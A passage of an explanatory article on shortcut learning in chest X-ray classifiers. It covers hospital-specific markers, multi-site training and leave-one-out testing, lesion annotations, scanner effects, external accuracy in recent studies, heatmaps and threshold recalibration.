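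Detectability measures how well a network can predict the attribute from the image. If the disease affects the image, G-AUDIT trains separate networks for patients with and without the disease, so that they can't predict the hospital just by detecting the disease. An attribute is a likely shortcut if both scores are high, but an expert still has to decide whether the attribute is a legitimate sign of disease.

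Drenkow and colleagues tested G-AUDIT on skin images, doctors' notes and intensive care records, but not on chest radiographs. The skin dataset contained 25,331 images, and the task was to recognise cancer:

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Original image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Original image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
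| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The networks could detect each image's original height and width even though the team had resized every image to the same dimensions. The original size is probably a proxy for the camera or the clinic.

To estimate how much damage a marker with a utility as low as 0.05 could do, the team added a visible watermark that matched the label to varying degrees, trained a classifier each time, and tested it with the watermark reversed. At the utilities in the first three rows, the AUC fell by about 0.2. With equal numbers of positive and negative images, a watermark that matches the label in only about 63% of them has a utility of 0.05. Even a weak association can therefore do considerable harm if the network can easily detect the marker.

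A developer could run such an audit before and after a repair. Successful masking or harmonization should lower the hospital's detectability, while balancing the disease rates should lower its utility. But G-AUDIT can assess only recorded attributes, so it wouldn't flag an unusual lead letter unless the letter's style, or something closely linked to it such as the hospital, was recorded.

### Whether planted markers resemble real ones

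Critics often object that planted markers are easier to learn and remove than real ones. The black dot in the pneumonia dataset always had the same size and position, whereas lead letters vary in both, overlap the shoulder and come with differences in contrast and sharpness. An easily learned marker makes the test harder for adversarial training, which has to suppress a strong signal, but too easy for a masking program, which might find every dot and still miss faint letters.

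An obvious marker is useful for estimating the worst case. Drenkow and colleagues made theirs fully detectable so that the fall in AUC would be an approximate upper limit for real attributes of the same utility. A repair needs a more realistic test, and researchers have also planted less obvious signals. *Data AUDIT* (2023), the forerunner of G-AUDIT, reliably identified almost imperceptible artifacts. Zhang and colleagues trained their shortcut detectives only on planted differences, but the detectives also worked on a real COVID-19 dataset. Some planted signals therefore resemble real ones closely enough for a network to transfer what it has learned.

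*Look What the Probes Dragged In!* offers weaker support. Boland and colleagues had found that synthetic noise affected a network's early layers, while a synthetic square affected later ones. The MedCLIP researchers tested whether real shortcuts behave similarly by attaching 17 probes to successive layers. For pneumothorax on NIH images, the probes' confidence rose in the late layers, as expected for a localized object such as a drain. But it rose for pneumothorax patients both with and without drains, so signs of the disease could also explain the rise. On PadChest, confidence rose early, as expected for scanner noise, but one of the two scanners had only four pneumothorax images in the test set, and its images also had an "R" marker.

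In Bassi and colleagues' COVID-19 experiment, the two methods that resisted the planted shapes, ISNet and lung segmentation, were also the best of eight methods on outside images when no shapes had been planted. For tuberculosis, ISNet again came first, but lung segmentation came fifth, behind the attention-gated network, which the shapes had misled most and which came third. Resistance to a planted shape therefore doesn't reliably predict how a method will rank at a new hospital.

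A more realistic planted test would use lead letters cut from a hospital's real radiographs, vary their position and brightness, and reproduce the contrast and sharpness of that hospital's images. The developer could then vary the share of marked images to find when the repair fails.

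## Training on several hospitals and measuring accuracy at a new one

Masking, harmonization and adversarial training are meant to stop a classifier from using hospital-specific signals in a fixed set of images. A developer can also collect images from more hospitals, so that no single lettering style or tone curve is correlated with the disease. But adding a hospital can introduce a new shortcut, as happened with the pooled pneumonia model of 2018. The clearest check for shortcuts is to measure the classifier's accuracy at a hospital whose images were not used in training.

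### When a second hospital helps and when it hurts

Suppose Hospital A prints "PORTABLE" in its own typeface on bedside films, and these films show pneumonia more often than others. A network trained only at Hospital A can use the typeface to help predict pneumonia throughout its training set. If nine more hospitals of the same size join, each with its own typeface, A's typeface helps on only a tenth of the images, while haze in the lungs helps at all ten hospitals, so training favours the haze. Pooling data from several hospitals weakens this kind of shortcut without removing it, because a large network may still learn all ten typefaces.

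The benefit depends on every hospital contributing sick and healthy patients in similar proportions. Otherwise anything typical of a hospital predicts the disease again. Compton and Zhang list how common each finding is among the frontal images of four public datasets:

| Finding | MIMIC-CXR | CheXpert | NIH | PadChest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 6.8% | 2.4% | 1.3% | 4.8% |
| Edema | 11.8% | 26.0% | 2.1% | 1.2% |
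| Effusion | 23.2% | 40.3% | 11.9% | 6.0% |
| Pneumothorax | 4.2% | 9.3% | 4.7% | 0.3% |

Ranking the pooled MIMIC-CXR and NIH images by source alone would give an AUC of 0.62 for pneumonia and 0.51 for pneumothorax. Pooling these two hospitals can therefore create a shortcut for pneumonia but almost none for pneumothorax.

Compton and Zhang trained a DenseNet-121 on one dataset, then on that dataset plus a second, for every combination of datasets and each of nine labels. They tested both networks on new images from both hospitals and recorded the lowest accuracy among four groups, the sick and the healthy patients at each hospital. Adding the second dataset reduced this lowest accuracy in 47 of 108 settings (the 43% mentioned earlier), even though the added hospital was one of the two test hospitals. In 37 of the 47, accuracy rose for patients whom a hospital shortcut would classify correctly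 and fell for those it would misclassify.

The harm tended to be greatest when the added hospital had a much lower disease rate than the first. Adding a second dataset almost always helped networks detect an enlarged heart but rarely helped them detect pneumonia. Compton and Zhang suggest that a network relies more on cues to the hospital when the disease is hard to see.

Removing the letters would probably not have prevented this. A network trained on only the central 8 × 8 pixels of each 224 × 224 image, where markers rarely appear, still identified which of four datasets the image came from 73% of the time.

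### Balancing the hospitals and leaving one out

Balanced sampling makes the disease equally common at each hospital. Compton and Zhang did this by discarding healthy patients from the hospital with the lower rate. To raise NIH's pneumonia rate to that of MIMIC-CXR this way, a developer would have to discard about 91,000 of NIH's 113,000 images.

Balancing improved on the unbalanced mixture in 45 of the 47 settings where the second dataset had done harm, but it beat training on a single hospital in only 33 of the 47. It made things worse in 26 of the 61 settings where the second dataset had helped, probably because it threw away data. With balancing, the share of settings where training on two hospitals did worse than training on one fell from 43% to 27%. Reweighting keeps all the images, but it can make a few patients very influential, as the earlier example with 40 pneumonia patients showed.

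Neither method works if a hospital supplies only one class, as in the early COVID-19 datasets, so the developer needs positives and negatives from every site.

To estimate accuracy at a new hospital, developers can leave out each hospital in turn:

1. Set aside all the images from one hospital.
2. Train on the others, and use only their images to choose the settings and the operating threshold.
3. Test on the hospital set aside without changing the threshold.
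4. Repeat for every hospital and report each result separately.

*Learning Invariant Feature Representation to Improve Generalization across Chest X-ray Datasets* (2020) used this design with four datasets. With Stanford left out, ordinary training reached an AUC of 0.74 on new images from the three training sources and 0.65 at Stanford. With Deccan Hospital left out, the figures were 0.73 and 0.67. With NIH left out, the AUC was higher at NIH than on the training sources. Four hospitals give only four measurements of how well a method transfers, even if each supplies thousands of images.

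The same study designed a network to learn features common to all its sources, which raised the Stanford result to 0.70. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) made a broader comparison of such methods, with PadChest as the unseen hospital. None consistently beat ordinary training, and many did significantly worse.

### Labels drawn around the disease

A whole-image label indicates that a fracture is present, but not where it is. If a letter in the corner predicts that label, nothing in the training discourages the network from using the letter. Drawing a box around the fracture adds its location to the training data.

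Luo, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Annotation Granularity for Overcoming Shortcuts in Deep Learning-based Radiograph Diagnosis*, measured how much it helps to train on boxes drawn around lesions. Radiologists labelled 34,501 frontal radiographs from one institution for nine diseases and drew a box around every lesion. They then trained two networks on the same 28,673 images. CheXNet, a DenseNet-121, was trained only on whether each disease was present. CheXDet, an object detector, was trained to draw boxes and name the disease in each, and the score of its highest-scoring box was used for the whole image.

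The two networks did about equally well on internal tests once they had at least 40% of the training images. The external tests used NIH images relabelled by radiologists and PadChest images labelled by physicians. The AUCs were:

| Finding | Test images | Whole-image labels | Boxes | Boxes, a fifth of the images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nodule or mass | NIH | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Fracture | NIH | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
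| Pneumothorax | NIH | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| Nodule | PadChest | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| Fracture | PadChest | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Pneumonia | PadChest | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Enlarged heart | PadChest | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.88 |

Bounding boxes helped most with small lesions that can appear almost anywhere, and did not help with an enlarged heart, which is always in the same place. For nodules and fractures, boxes on a fifth of the images helped more than whole-image labels on all of them.

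The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the labels, because CheXDet also had a different design and used larger images (768 pixels wide instead of 512), which help with small lesions. But larger images should have helped on the internal test too, so the boxes probably account for much of the external gain. They did not eliminate the gap between internal and external performance. For fractures, CheXNet's AUC fell from 0.93 internally to 0.51 on NIH images, where CheXDet reached only 0.67. Luo and colleagues believe that CheXDet also learned shortcuts, though fewer than CheXNet.

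Luo and colleagues also tried adding images instead of boxes. They added 179,919 CheXpert images to CheXNet's training set, more than six times the original number. On the internal test, CheXNet got worse for four of the nine diseases and showed no significant change for the rest. On PadChest, it got better for three findings and worse for three. Luo and colleagues point to CheXpert's software-made labels and older patients. CheXpert also has no separate label for any of the four findings that got worse on the internal test (mass, nodule, tuberculosis and calcified aorta), so mismatched labels may have done more harm than the change of hospital.

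#### Outlining the air in a collapsed lung

Rueckel, Huemmer and colleagues (2021), in *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs*, tested whether training with outlines reduces reliance on a known shortcut, the chest tube. They used 3,062 radiographs of patients lying down at a Munich hospital. Tubes were visible in 74.9% of patients with a pneumothorax on one side and in 12.7% of patients without a pneumothorax. By the formula for ranking by source, a program that detected only tubes would reach an AUC of 0.81 on this test. Two algorithms trained on public images without outlines reached 0.778 at most.

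The team trained its final algorithm on images in which annotators had outlined the air gap in every positive case, and it scored 0.877. An intermediate version, with outlines for 47% of its positive cases, scored 0.726. When none of the positive test images showed a tube, the intermediate version scored 0.601 and the final one 0.831. When all of them did, they scored 0.767 and 0.892, respectively. The final algorithm depended much less on tubes, but it still found treated patients more easily than untreated ones.

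Outlines can't be the whole explanation, since the intermediate version had many of them and did worse than the best algorithm without any. The final version was also trained on images from several additional clinical sites, including the test hospital. That hospital supplied 3.38% of the training images, or about 2,500, so the result of 0.877 does not come from a fully external test.

Both kinds of annotation take radiologists' time, but neither requires the developer to know the shortcut in advance. Rueckel and colleagues suggest that marking the disease could also suppress confounders that nobody has noticed.

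### Equal disease rates, different X-ray machines

Images can differ between hospitals even when each hospital has the same proportion of patients with the disease. Menéndez Fernández-Miranda, Marqués Fraguela and colleagues (2024), in *A retrospective study of deep learning generalization across two centers*, separated the effect of the hospital from that of the machine. They collected 924 radiographs from two hospitals in northern Spain. Both hospitals used the same model of Fujifilm machine, and the second also had machines from Carestream and General Electric (GE). In every subset, half the patients had COVID-19 and half were healthy, so neither hospital nor machine predicted the label.

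The team trained a network on 300 Fujifilm images from the first hospital and tested it on 94 images from each combination:

| Test images | Change from the training hospital | Fall in AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Fujifilm, second hospital | Hospital | 0.098 |
| Carestream, second hospital | Hospital and image processing | 0.189 |
| GE, second hospital | Hospital, image processing and response function | 0.335 |

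The response function, which describes how the recorded signal grows with the X-ray dose, was logarithmic for Fujifilm and Carestream and linear for GE. On the GE images, the network did no better than guessing. It had no hospital shortcut to use, so the likely cause is that the lungs looked different from those in the training images. The researchers only rescaled the grey values to run from 0 to 1, which doesn't correct a curved response. Histogram equalization, which improved accuracy at one of the Indonesian hospitals in the study by Shin and colleagues, might have helped here too.

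The test images fell into three groups when the team sorted them by the network's features, one for each manufacturer, and the Fujifilm images from the two hospitals mixed. The result was the same after the team cropped the images to the centre to exclude metal markers. In this study, the features varied more with the machine's manufacturer than with the hospital or the disease.

Including 98 GE images in the training set lowered the AUC on the first hospital's Fujifilm images by 0.052 to 0.080, depending on the comparison. Menéndez Fernández-Miranda and colleagues propose training a separate network for each device model, but that conclusion is premature. They kept the training set at 300 images, so the GE images replaced Fujifilm ones. They also tested only the Fujifilm-trained network on the other machines, so the experiment can't show whether a mixed training set would have helped there.

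### Accuracy at unseen hospitals in 2025 and 2026

The bleakest recent figures come from Rafferty and Rajan, whose September 2025 study trained seven network designs on each of four datasets. Averaged over the seven designs, the AUCs were:

| Trained on | CheXpert | MIMIC-CXR | NIH | PadChest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | **0.81** | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| MIMIC-CXR | 0.52 | **0.86** | 0.56 | 0.67 |
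| NIH | 0.51 | 0.62 | **0.90** | 0.82 |
| PadChest | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.81 | **0.94** |

The bold figures are from internal tests. The average fell from 0.88 internally to 0.63 externally, and several combinations performed close to chance. Rafferty and Rajan also trained a network to identify which dataset an image came from, and it reached an F1 score of 0.993. They warn that disease classifiers may use the same cues. But an easily recognised source doesn't always mean poor transfer. Their source classifier identified PadChest perfectly and NIH almost perfectly, yet disease classifiers transferred fairly well between those two datasets.

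Other studies of the same hospitals report much higher external scores. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (November 2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained a DenseNet-121 on NIH images and tested it on images from Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. Zhang, Lam and colleagues (November 2026), in *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?*, trained the same design on CheXpert and tested it on MIMIC-CXR. Chamveha, Promwiset and colleagues (July 2026), in *From Classification to Localization and Clinical Validation*, described a commercial system, also built on DenseNet-121, trained on 874,858 radiographs from one Bangkok hospital.

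| Training hospital | New hospital | Findings | Internal AUC | External AUC | Labels, internal / external test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | Stanford | 8 | 0.857 | 0.824 | Software / radiologists |
| NIH | Hanoi (two hospitals) | 10 | 0.829 | 0.893 | Software / radiologists |
| Stanford | Boston | Pneumothorax | 0.935 | 0.810 | Radiologists / software |
| Stanford | Boston | Effusion | 0.926 | 0.853 | Radiologists / software |
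| Bangkok | 13 Thai hospitals | 9 | 0.994 | 0.970 | Radiologists / radiologists |

External AUC is therefore no longer generally low. NIH-trained networks averaged 0.51 on CheXpert in the 2025 study, but Chapagai's team reached 0.824 at the same hospital. Cleaner test labels can't explain most of such differences, because in Boston, where the 2025 average was 0.63, Zhang, Lam and colleagues reached 0.81 and 0.85 with software-made labels.

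The amount of training data may matter. After reducing the common classes, Rafferty and Rajan had only 14,180 CheXpert images in total, while Zhang, Lam and colleagues trained on 191,027. The 2025 results were also erratic. Two similar networks trained on MIMIC-CXR had internal AUCs of 0.872 and 0.875 but scored 0.860 and 0.485 on PadChest. A difference that large suggests that details of the training or image preparation, as well as differences between hospitals, caused some of the lowest scores.

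The Thai result is the most encouraging, and the study had the most favourable conditions. Radiologists checked the labels, and the training images were all good-quality PA films of adults, with no portable films. Several authors work for the company that sells the system. The result still shows that a network trained at a single hospital can rank patients well at many others.

### Good ranking at the wrong threshold

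Accuracy at a fixed operating threshold transfers much less reliably. The Thai system's average sensitivity fell from 92.4% to 82.2% at the 13 hospitals, and its specificity from 98.6% to 95.9%. For partial lung collapse, sensitivity was only 66.9%, although the AUC was 0.983.

The DenseNet-121 trained on NIH images changed more drastically:

| Finding at Stanford | Sensitivity at NIH | Sensitivity at Stanford |
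|---|---|---|
| Edema | 42.4% | 0.8% |
| Enlarged heart | 40.9% | 13.6% |

At the old threshold, it detected edema in about one of 121 patients at Stanford who had it. Its AUC for both findings there was above 0.82, so it still ranked most sick patients above most healthy ones, but the scores had moved below the threshold. Sensitivity can also rise at a new hospital. In the same study, a vision transformer's sensitivity for partial lung collapse was 49.5% at NIH and 70.0% at Stanford.

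In the 2025 study, most networks flagged too many patients instead. A ResNet50 trained on NIH images had a sensitivity of 99.9% and a specificity of 0.1% on MIMIC-CXR, meaning it flagged nearly everyone. Its AUC was 0.664, so a better threshold would have helped but would not have made it a good classifier.

### What else changes between hospitals

A fall in AUC can come from the labels used to measure it. Let *e*₁ be the share of images labelled positive that are really negative, and *e*₀ the share labelled negative that are really positive. If the errors are random, then

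measured AUC = ½ + (1 − *e*₁ − *e*₀)(true AUC − ½)

The rise from 0.829 at NIH to 0.893 in Hanoi fits this explanation. If the Hanoi labels were perfect and the network worked equally well at both places, NIH label errors with *e*₁ + *e*₀ = 0.16 would account for the whole rise. Chapagai and colleagues also attribute the rise to cleaner labels.

By the same reasoning, the small fall at Stanford may understate the real loss. Radiologists labelled the Stanford images too, which should have raised the score. With the same rate of label errors, the true AUC at NIH would be about 0.93 and the loss at Stanford about 0.10, not 0.03. In the study by Zhang, Lam and colleagues, the labels were cleaner at the training hospital, so part of the fall may come from errors by the software that labelled the Boston images. Their internal test also had only 202 images, which they had already used to choose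 the best version of each network.

The patients and X-ray views differ as well. The median age was 48 in the NIH test set and 62 among the Stanford patients with a recorded age. AP films made up 38% of the NIH images and 84% of the Stanford images with a recorded view, while all the Hanoi images were PA. Older patients imaged at the bedside are harder to diagnose for reasons unrelated to shortcuts.

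Differences in severity alone can change the AUC as much as a change of hospital. In the Munich study, the final algorithm's AUC was 0.877 for pneumothorax of any size and 0.966 for air gaps wider than 2 cm. A hospital that sees mostly large pneumothoraces would therefore measure a much higher AUC with the same software. To attribute a drop in AUC at a new hospital to shortcuts, researchers would have to compare patients with disease of similar severity, labeled in the same way, or change the suspected shortcut directly, as in the marker swaps.

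### Heatmaps as a warning of errors

Some developers show a heatmap beside each diagnosis so that a doctor can notice when the network is looking in the wrong place. Chapagai and colleagues tested whether this reveals errors at a new hospital. For each heatmap they calculated

enrichment = share of the heatmap inside the chest / share of the image that the chest covers

They then built an error detector from the network's confidence and how much its score changed when they mirrored the image. If wrong diagnoses came with heatmaps outside the chest, adding enrichment should have improved the detector. It never raised the AUC by more than 0.011, even at the upper end of the confidence intervals.

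For DenseNet-121 in Hanoi, enrichment made the detector worse. Heatmaps concentrated on the chest were associated with slightly more errors at NIH, the training hospital, but with fewer in Hanoi, so a rule learned at NIH was backwards in Hanoi. Keeping only the more confident half of the positive findings in Hanoi cut the share of false ones from 56.6% to 42.1%, while keeping the half with the highest enrichment cut it to just 50.3%. The study measured one property of heatmaps and did not test how radiologists would use them, but it gives a hospital little reason to rely on heatmaps for safety.

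### Local recalibration

Recalibration changes the scores or the threshold and leaves the network alone. The simplest version corrects for a new disease rate. If the rate changes from π to π′, and the scores were accurate probabilities at the old hospital, Bayes' rule gives

new odds = old odds × [π′/(1 − π′)] / [π/(1 − π)]

When a classifier moves from a hospital where 4% of patients have pneumonia to one where 36% do, the odds of pneumonia are 13.5 times higher, and a score of 10% becomes 60% after adjusting for the difference.

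Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023), in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, developed a procedure for classifiers whose scores are not accurate to begin with. It needs an estimate of the new disease rate but no labelled images from the new hospital. For a yes/no diagnosis, it replaces the log odds *z* with

*z*′ = *z*/*t* + *b*

and fits *t* and *b* on the old hospital's images, weighting sick and healthy patients to match the new rate. In simulations on 24 yes/no tasks with medical images, this reduced the cost of wrong decisions by an average of 25%.

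A common alternative, temperature scaling, uses only *t*. It can make scores more or less extreme, but it leaves a score of 50% unchanged, so it can't raise or lower all the scores together. It can also do harm at a new hospital. Zhang, Lam and colleagues fitted *t* at Stanford, where the networks had been underconfident, and got values below 1, which make scores more extreme. In Boston, these values raised the average confidence of wrong answers for all four combinations of network and finding, for example from 72.1% to 76.4% for ResNet-50 and effusion.

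The correction for disease rates assumes that patients with the disease look the same at both hospitals, and that patients without it do too. Godau and colleagues state this assumption and still call for a test on local data. The assumption failed for edema at Stanford, where sensitivity fell. Sensitivity is measured only on patients who have the disease, so a change in the disease rate can't lower it. The network must have scored edema patients lower at Stanford than at NIH, whether because of their images, their illness or the way radiologists defined edema.

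Another method uses unlabelled images from the new hospital to shift the classifier's scores until their distribution matches the old hospital's. This corrects for a change of scanner but assumes the disease rate is the same at both hospitals. *Distilling Pathology Foundation Models for Mitotic Figure Classification* (2026) tested the method on finding dividing cells in microscope images. On images from a new scanner with the natural share of dividing cells, the method raised one network's F1 score from 0.725 to 0.760. When the researchers changed that share to 20%, below the 32% to 45% on the original scanners, the method lowered the F1 score from 0.609 to 0.566 because it kept flagging as many cells as before.

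Without labels, a hospital can't easily tell whether its scores shifted because of the scanner or because more of its patients are sick. Chapagai and colleagues recommend the safer course of choosing the threshold on a labelled local sample. The sample must contain enough positive images to estimate sensitivity well. With 50 positive images and a true sensitivity of 90%, the estimate is uncertain by about 8 percentage points either way. If 2% of patients have the disease, finding 50 of them takes about 2,500 radiographs.

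A new threshold could fix much of the edema failure at Stanford. If the scores of patients with and without edema follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.83 allows sensitivity and specificity of 75% each. The classifier would then detect three quarters of the patients with edema instead of one in 121, but a quarter of the patients without edema would still get a false alarm.

Recalibration can't improve on that, because moving every score by the same rule leaves the patients in the same order. No threshold would have worked on the GE images in the Spanish study, where the network did no better than chance. One threshold may also fail within a single hospital if its departments use different machines, as at Mount Sinai, and each machine shifts the scores differently. A separate threshold for each machine could correct that, but it wouldn't help with a network that detects chest tubes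 instead of collapsed lungs, because the untreated patients would still rank below the treated ones.
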